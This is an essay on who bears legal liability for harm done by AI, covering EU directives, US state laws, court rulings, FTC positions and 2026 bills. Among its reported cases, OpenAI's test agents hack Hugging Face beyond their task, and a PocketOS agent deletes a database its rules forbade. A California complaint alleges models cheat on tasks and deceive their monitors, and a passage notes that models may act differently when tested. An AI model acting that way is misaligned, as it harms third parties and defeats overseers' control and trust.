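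Sacks had also called Amodei's approach a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks prefers to rely on product liability to discipline developers. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. As of early December, Congress had passed none of these measures. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects their passage to become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

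### What each kind of rule can catch

The best case for regulating uses is that many harms don't exist until someone chooses a use. Suppose two employers use the same model to score job applicants, and women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men's. One employer interviews everyone who scores above the median man, and the other interviews only those who score above 95% of men. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each, the first interviews 500 men and about 420 women, and the second interviews 50 men and about 33 women. Women are therefore about 84% as likely as men to get an interview at the first employer, but only about 66% as likely at the second. The model's developer could not have found this difference by testing the model alone, because it depends on the cutoff each employer chose.

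Regulators who know employment or medicine can also judge such harms better than an agency that knows only AI. A rule about hiring applies equally to a huge model, a small one and a spreadsheet, so it doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. It also leaves researchers and small companies free to build models without asking permission.

The best argument against relying on the regulation of uses is that some harms leave no suitable user to regulate. At Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own test, and the agents chose a target that nobody had given them. Hacking was already illegal, but no rule would have made OpenAI secure its tests beforehand. Malicious users may be anonymous, abroad or willing to die, and punishment deters such people badly. A developer can also correct a fault once for everyone, while 10,000 customers would each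 have to find it and work around it, mostly without access to the training records.

Rules for models depend on tests, and a reward-seeking model could pass a required test but behave differently in use. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies partly addresses this, since the evaluators could examine logs and training as well as test scores. But someone would still have to recognise the warning signs, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

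## Courts and statutes on who answers for harm done by AI

People who call AI just a tool usually add that a person or company, never the machine, must answer for harm done by AI. Legislatures and courts have mostly agreed, but they have differed on which person or company should pay and what the victim must prove. Negligence law requires the victim to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability someone must pay even if they took care.

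### Electronic persons

The European Parliament challenged this view in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose a law. The Parliament argued that as robots become more autonomous, they are harder to regard as "simple tools" of a maker, owner or user. It feared that when a robot made its own decisions, existing rules might not hold anyone responsible for harm to a victim.

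The resolution listed six options for the Commission to study, five of which concerned compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The sixth was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. The members also wrote that, at least for the time being, a human had to be responsible. Their definition of a smart robot required some physical body, so a chatbot would not have qualified.

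An electronic person would have worked somewhat like a company, which can own property and be sued in its own name. Nobody thinks a company has feelings, so legal personhood does not depend on consciousness. But a legal person can pay only what it has. If a robot with a fund of €100,000 caused €1 million of damage, a victim who could sue only the robot would be left €900,000 short. Making the robot a person would add little if the victim could also sue the manufacturer.

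In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter calling the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's idea of robots. They also argued that neither existing model of a legal person would fit. A robot modelled on a human being might acquire human rights at the expense of people's own (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), while one modelled on a company would need people to represent and direct it (letter quoted in UP' Magazine).

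The objection about human rights is the weaker one, because legislators could let people sue a robot without giving it any other legal capacity. The practical danger was that the proposal would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot, as The Irish Times reported in *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. The British group that called robots "multi-use tools" had also feared this shift.

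By October 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) says they do not need it, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It concedes that tracing a specific harmful action to a human decision may be impossible. Its solution is to make everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable, with strict liability for high-risk autonomous systems. The Parliament did not go back to calling these systems simple tools, having concluded that people could be held liable whether or not the systems fit that description.

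### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Prohibition of AI Personhood*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but leaves corporations as legal persons. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's version, in Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), also covers plants, weather and bodies of water, which suggests that its drafters also had campaigns for the rights of nature in mind.

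Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, called AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which counts bills in five more states, objects that such laws are premature and close the question permanently. They do not close it permanently, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

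Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood have little effect on who pays for the harm they do. A hammer has no rights, but someone it injures may still have a claim against the manufacturer, the shop or the carpenter who dropped it. Similarly, a ban on AI personhood means that the machine can't be a defendant, but it doesn't determine who else is liable. It also doesn't prevent jurors from blaming the victim. Some mock jurors assigned the victim a larger share of the blame after learning that an AI system could not be at fault.

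### When a tool is a product

Calling AI a tool can increase its maker's liability. If the head of a new hammer flies off and hits someone, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it made the hammer carefully. But legislators wrote the rules on defective products for physical goods, and lawyers long disputed whether software was a product at all.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't use the directive directly against a company, though judges must interpret national law to fit it as far as they can.

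If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin, the revised directive requires her to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

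The patient also gets help with proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company disproves it.

The revised directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped PocketOS when its database was deleted or Hugging Face when its servers were hacked. A company can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for learned systems, because their behaviour sometimes surprises the whole field.

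Harmful advice is also hard to fit into product liability law. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive likewise excludes information. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a lawyer could describe the case as defective software or as incorrect information, but the injured user could claim under the directive only on the first description.

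The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those brought by companies and those about discrimination. For example, if an employer illegally let a hiring program reject applicants without human oversight, a rejected applicant would have had to prove that the employer broke its duty and that the program's decision harmed her. The court could then have presumed that the lack of oversight influenced the decision, as long as this was likely.

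The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation just as companies were deploying more agents.

| Law | What the claimant must prove | Help with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and the link between them | Disclosure of evidence; presumptions of defect and of the link |
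| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault, damage, and that the AI's output caused the damage | Disclosure for high-risk systems; presumed link between the fault and the output |
| National law on fault | Usually fault, damage and every link between them | Depends on the country |

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page of the site, where the airline's policy was not to give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the company to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

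Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Liability* that Air Canada disclaimed the chatbot's promises because it was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to, so they may make it sound bolder than it was. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. Moffatt, the customer, received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

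The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence. The case was also easy, because the correct information was already on the airline's website and the tribunal could rely on ordinary negligence. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a company is liable when it takes reasonable care and its chatbot is still wrong.

Schneier argues more broadly from the case that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Contracts that a company's human agents sign for it bind the company. If it could disown the same contracts when software made them, it would have a reason to replace its staff with software. This is a good argument for holding the deployer liable, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should be liable too.

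Job applicants accused Workday, which sells software for screening applications, of discrimination. An American court let their claims proceed on the theory that the software functioned as an agent of the employers using it, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Calling the software an "agent" extended the company's responsibility in this case, because the theory could make Workday directly liable.

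### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She argued that the app was a defective product, partly because it did not check users' ages. The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output as speech.

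In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

Garcia's case was a success for the view that AI is a product and that its makers are liable as manufacturers. But the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, so she assumed Garcia's factual allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

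The distinction between design and expression will also be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But a chatbot's tendency to stay in character when a child mentions self-harm looks like a design defect because the developer's training produced it, yet it appears only in the chatbot's words.

### Two German rulings on AI summaries

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" alongside the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Searching for the two together produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions. The model had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected them, and the first source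 listed did not mention the publisher.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which displays other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only once someone had told it of an obvious violation. It added that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

A regional court rejected these arguments on 28 May 2026. LG München I (2026) holds that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. The court compared people who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page, where a false statement can be unlawful whatever the inside pages contain. It also reasoned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never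 made the accusations.

Google could in principle claim freedom of expression, but the court gave this little weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and was not anyone's conviction. The court therefore treated the AI as an instrument both when it attributed the AI's words to Google and when it denied those words the protection it would give a person's opinion.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling has several limits:

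- It is an interim order to stop making the statements, and the court refused part of what the publishers asked for. Such an order does not require fault, whereas damages in German law usually do.
- The court suggested that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained.
- Google is set to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

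Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. He multiplies an error rate of about 10% by 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. His figure assumes every search produces a summary. Few of the errors would defame anyone, and if Google had to act only after complaints, it could probably keep the feature. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's defence that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. The court found that the overview in this case had not done so.

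Four days later, a Berlin court described the same kind of feature very differently. A perfume company had sued a search engine's operator over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court rejected the claim, calling the summaries merely a new format for search results (LG Berlin II, 2026). It held that the operator has no determining influence on their content, which depends on what other people have published.

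The two results are compatible. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, which the operator would have infringed only by using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also described products that other websites had compared with the brands, whereas the Munich overview had invented a connection. But the courts disagree about who controls an AI summary. The Munich court treated the model as Google's instrument and held Google responsible for what it produced, while the Berlin court did not hold the operator responsible because it considered the model a neutral instrument for finding other people's information.

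### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The bill's sponsor calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

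Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include systems that vary in their level of autonomy. The law does not deny that AI can act by itself; it only prevents a company from using that autonomy to avoid paying for harm.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) leaves several defences available. The original bill did not mention them, but legislators added a clause to preserve them before it passed.

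| Argument by the travel company | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to cancel by itself." | No |
| "The hotel had already closed, so the cancellation made no difference." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The customer gave the agent the wrong dates." | Yes, as evidence of the customer's fault |
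| "The developer sent us a faulty update." | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

If the jury finds the customer 20% at fault, for example, she receives $8,000. She must also have a valid claim, because the law creates no new duty of care and no strict liability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

A company can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm, but it can argue that no careful company would have foreseen what the AI did. When an AI system has learned its behavior, both defenses may describe the same event. A court that accepts the foreseeability argument could therefore give it some of the same effect as the barred defense, leaving the victim without compensation.

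### Harm that nobody could foresee

In a 2004 paper, "The responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person knows enough about how it will behave and has enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, this is usually the operator, or the manufacturer if the machine doesn't work as specified. But a learning machine can change its behaviour while in use, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do even if both have done everything properly. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

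Suppose a shop's delivery robot learns over thousands of trips that cutting across a cycle path saves time, and it knocks down a cyclist. The manufacturer tested the robot well and the shop followed the manual. If nobody could have foreseen the new behaviour, the cyclist has no claim in negligence.

Medsker and Virmani dispute that autonomy explains such accidents. They argue that the word "autonomous" hides the decisions people made about a system's training, permissions and use. But they write that no individual fully controls what an agent does. If so, the people whose decisions led to an accident will not always have been careless, and a victim who has to prove carelessness may lose.

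A common reply to Matthias is that the law has long dealt with things that nobody fully controls, such as animals. The Parliament made this comparison in its 2020 resolution, noting that many countries impose strict liability for a risk that a person "cannot control, like animals". Under the German Civil Code, the keeper of a pet dog must pay if it injures someone, however careful the keeper was. The keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's cow, can avoid paying by proving reasonable care. Legislators face a similar choice with AI, since strict liability protects victims better but makes a useful activity more expensive.

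As with dogs, the law can make someone pay for harm without proof that they had control, so the gap need not leave the cyclist without compensation. But a dog's keeper may have to pay despite having done nothing wrong, so liability does not settle whether the person who pays deserves blame, which was the harder part of Matthias's problem.

It is also harder to say who "keeps" an AI system than who keeps a dog. A dog usually lives with its keeper, and the breeder rarely pays for a bite. A model may run in thousands of products, and its developer often has far more influence over it than a breeder has over a grown dog. The 2020 resolution proposed letting a victim collect the full amount from any operator, after which the operators would divide the cost in proportion to their control. If the cyclist's injuries cost €100,000 and the shop had 30% of the control, she could collect everything from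 the shop, which could then recover €70,000 from the company that ran the robot's software.

Some people compare AI to animals to argue that companies should pay for the harm it does. But the law makes keepers pay for harm done by their animals largely because animals act on their own impulses and may not obey, so people who make this comparison concede much of what makes the word "tool" reassuring.

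## The 2026 dispute in the United States over liability for AI agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares AI to tools, not animals, but he drew different conclusions from the comparison in 2024 and 2026.

### The Rytr dissent

Rytr sold a package of more than 40 writing tools for text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool wrote product reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive consumers, because the reviews included specific details the customers had never supplied. Rytr settled by promising not to offer the feature again.

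*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objected that the FTC had not identified a single published false review. The FTC's legal theory came from a 1922 case about a clothing company that supplied shops with goods falsely labelled as wool. Ferguson argued that the theory applied to suppliers of misleading sales material, and to products that are deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as boards made for illegal lotteries, but not to a program that can draft an honest review as easily as a false one. Otherwise, he wrote, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be breaking the law too.

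Ferguson also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's video recorders. Some buyers used them to copy broadcasts illegally, but Sony could keep selling them because they had substantial legal uses. He thought the law should punish people who lie and steal with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment".

This argument favors regulating uses, but it does not fully protect toolmakers. Ferguson accepted that a maker is liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use the product to deceive people. He also noted that a company can be liable for its marketing partners' deception if it knows about the deception, has the authority to control it and lets it continue.

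The FTC, chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr settlement in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that he and the only other remaining commissioner acted after a review under the president's AI Action Plan.

### Ferguson's position in 2026

Ferguson made the tool argument again at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he described human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for harm they had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he suggested developers should be liable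 when they instruct agents in security tests that end in real hacks.

The two positions are largely consistent under those tests. Rytr sold a program, and its customers decided what to write with it. OpenAI ran its agents itself, so it was both the maker and the user, and a rule that punishes users would cover it. There was also an actual victim, unlike in the Rytr case.

OpenAI also comes much closer than Rytr to meeting Ferguson's conditions about knowledge and control. It knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, and it had the authority to stop the tests. Some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the attack. A court might still find that these facts gave OpenAI no reason to expect an attack on another company. Whether OpenAI had such a reason would also have mattered under the reasoning of the 2024 dissent.

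Ferguson has also been consistently suspicious of dramatic talk about AI. In 2024 he wrote that AI companies do not push back hard against all the alarming predictions, since these may help them attract investors and engineers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that on 15 September 2026 he doubted the companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

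Ferguson's positions are harder to reconcile when a customer's agent does something nobody asked for. At PocketOS, an agent doing a routine job deleted the company's database, which its rules forbade. Ferguson's remark about tools doesn't identify who should pay, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Under his 2024 test, Anthropic, which made the model, would probably not be liable unless it had reason to expect this kind of deletion.

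What a developer has "reason to know" also changes over time. After the summer of 2026, developers could hardly say they had no reason to expect an agent to hack anyone. Someone could therefore apply the same standard in both years and hold more companies liable in the second.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

Ferguson said in the same speech that it was too early for new laws. He first wanted to see whether product liability and consumer protection law were enough, and he warned Congress against listening only to established AI companies about how to regulate them.

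Like David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. He told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted by Stanciuc). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

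Bessent's statement goes further than Ferguson's dissent, and it conflicts with the idea that the law should leave makers alone. If creators were liable for everything they built, the motor manufacturer in Andrew Ng's example would have to pay when someone put its motor in a bomb. Lawsuits don't require licences or inspections, but they can still put heavy pressure on model makers.

It is unclear how much pressure they would create. Eastland reports that courts have few precedents on who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Developers and the companies that deploy agents both influence an agent's behaviour, so each can blame the other.

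The administration has also demanded things that existing law may not require. On 9 October, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and threatened them with unspecified consequences. At a Senate hearing nine days earlier, Senator Ruben Gallego had complained that companies did not have to report rogue models.

The FTC has begun to use its existing powers. On 30 September a senior official told Reuters the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, and planned to demand information and compel executives to testify. The investigation also covers the evaluator METR. Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue agents. The official said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

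Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can also enforce promises like those in the White House accord. A company that publicly promises safety checks and then skips them may be deceiving its customers. This would make the promises partly enforceable, though only against companies that had made them.

### Hacking without intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Robert Tappan Morris, whose worm stalled much of the early internet, argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause damage. He lost in 1991 because the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

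That ruling would not help prosecutors much against OpenAI. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its agents to break into a practice program and nothing else. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to find a person who intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the Senate hearing on 30 September that laws against hacking can be hard to apply in cases involving AI agents. He said these laws require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He nevertheless does not regard agents as independent of the companies that create them (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

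Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, gave a starker warning: an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc).

Ohm was more optimistic about the civil courts. He told senators that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state law on negligence and similar wrongs could hold AI companies accountable. He praised judge-made law for adapting old principles to new situations. Weil's warning is most convincing when both the developer and the deployer took reasonable care, since a careless company could still lose a civil case.

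Calling an agent a tool makes the intent problem harder to solve. If an employee hacks a rival to benefit their employer, American courts can treat the employee's intention as the company's, but a tool has no intention to attribute to anyone. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling that a person, and not the agentic tool, does the "accessing," only a human or a company can be the offender, and someone would still have to show that this offender meant to do it. Without that proof, the view that only people can be responsible could leave nobody guilty.

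There is no such gap when a person uses AI as a weapon. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the senators about a model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, with more than 2,800 attempts to get past its passwords. Existing law covers this case because the attacker intended the break-in.

### Proposals in Congress

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, disagrees with the White House about new legislation. He said of AI agents, "at the end of the day, they're a product", and said their makers should be responsible if reckless design leads to serious harm. Roll Call reports that most Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

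Hawley did not call agents products to reassure people. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley's witnesses mostly expected developers to lose the ability to control advanced systems. Hawley complained that AI executives say a product is out of control and immediately deny responsibility for it.

#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to amend the hacking law itself. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main provisions of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

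- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses.
- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

The bill would fill much of the gap that Ohm described, because prosecutors could rely on what a developer knew about its model's abilities instead of proving that the developer intended a particular break-in. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

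It is less clear how careless a developer would have to be. Hawley spoke of "reckless" design, which usually means ignoring a known danger. But failing to use reasonable safeguards against a danger the developer should have known about sounds more like ordinary negligence. The difference would matter a great deal to an executive facing prison, since criminal law seldom punishes ordinary negligence.

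*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it.

#### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act for comment. The bill would make even developers who had taken reasonable care liable for harm done by their agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These could include a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests that harmed it.

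Strict liability changes the legal risk a careful developer faces. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. It reduces the expected harm by $4 million a year, from $5 million to $1 million, so a court would probably consider a developer careless for leaving it out.

Under negligence law, a developer that installs the safeguard has met its duty, so the victim bears the $100 million loss if the break-in happens anyway. Under strict liability the developer would pay, which gives it a reason to look for further safeguards, including ones a judge would not know about, or to run fewer dangerous tests. But it may also hold back useful products, because it would pay for all the harm they caused while receiving only part of the benefit.

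The Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group that Anthony Aguirre co-founded, gives another reason for strict liability. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company that built a model has access to the evidence about its design and training. It also compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. The comparison fits the testing of models that can attack infrastructure better than it fits a chatbot that drafts emails.

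Ohm's version of strict liability is narrower than Trahan's. According to LaCasse, Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers, but only for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to a cyberattack. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue them under the hacking law when an agent carries out an attack.

Congress had passed neither the Hawley–Murphy bill nor the CLAIM Act by early December 2026. On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

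### One break-in under four laws

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to compare the prices of refrigerated transport. The wholesaler tells the agent to use only public web pages, but one trucking company shows its prices only to registered customers. The agent finds a flaw in the company's login page, gets in and copies the price list. In the process it corrupts the booking system, and the trucking company loses $2 million.

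Who pays depends on what the people involved did beforehand. The developer might have seen the model break into websites during testing and released it without fixing the problem, or an employee at the wholesaler might have overridden the usual instructions and ordered the break-in.

| Law | Everyone took reasonable care | The developer ignored its test results | The wholesaler's employee ordered the break-in |
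|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and similar civil claims | Nobody, so the trucking company bears the loss | The developer | The wholesaler |
| Strict liability for developers | The developer | The developer | The wholesaler, and possibly the developer too |
| Hacking law today | Nobody | Probably nobody, because the developer did not intend this access | The employee, and probably the wholesaler |
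| Hawley–Murphy bill | Probably nobody | The developer, which might also face prosecution | The wholesaler, which might also face prosecution |

If everyone was careful, only strict liability would compensate the trucking company. Ohm's version would not, because nobody was injured. The Hawley–Murphy bill would matter most if the developer was careless, because it would allow a prosecution that current law probably does not.

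The negligence claim would be harder to win than it looks in the table. Courts in many states restrict claims for purely financial losses, and the trucking company would need to get the developer's test results to show that the developer had ignored them. The current hacking law also lets some victims sue for their losses, but only if they can show that someone violated it.

A contract could also shift the cost. The developer's terms might require the wholesaler to reimburse it for any claim, and a small business would then pay for a fault in a model it couldn't inspect. The Future of Life Institute's proposed product liability law would void such terms, according to the group's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The law would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, much as the European Parliament proposed for operators in 2020.

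People who think existing law is enough can accept everything in the table. They might say that a loss nobody could reasonably have prevented should stay with whoever suffers it, as when a storm blows a tree onto a parked car. The trucking company could reply that the wholesaler chose to use the agent and the developer chose to sell it, while it made no such choice. The disagreement is about who should bear the cost of a risky but useful activity, and calling the agent a tool doesn't settle it.

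### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws that predate AI agents, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and the other against public nuisances. Public nuisances are activities that endanger the community. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI intended its agents to hack anyone.

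The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without their usual safeguards, in an environment with exploitable flaws, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. In the complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta and Ferguson both reject the word "rogue", but for nearly opposite reasons. Ferguson said that agents had done what they were told. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions", cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. In his account, the company is responsible because it knew that its agents might disobey. His argument for the company's responsibility is therefore stronger without the claim that agents do what they are told.

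The complaint also says that the models do not behave predictably. This is compatible with the attack being foreseeable, because a company can foresee a type of accident without knowing when or how it will happen. A circus that keeps a tiger behind a weak fence can foresee an attack on a visitor without knowing which one. OpenAI might argue that it had foreseen cheating on the exercises but not a coordinated attack on another company. California's ban on blaming the machine still allows arguments about foreseeability, so much of the case could depend on what the company's staff knew before July.

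Even the state has had difficulty getting that evidence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, it supports the argument that ordinary victims could not prove negligence, since they have fewer legal powers than an attorney general.

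The nuisance claim is more uncertain. States have used public nuisance law against companies that sold lead paint and opioids, with mixed results, partly because some judges doubted that the law covers the sale of a legal product. California has an advantage here because its case concerns what OpenAI did with its own models, which is more like a factory letting fumes drift over its neighbours than a shop selling paint.

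OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

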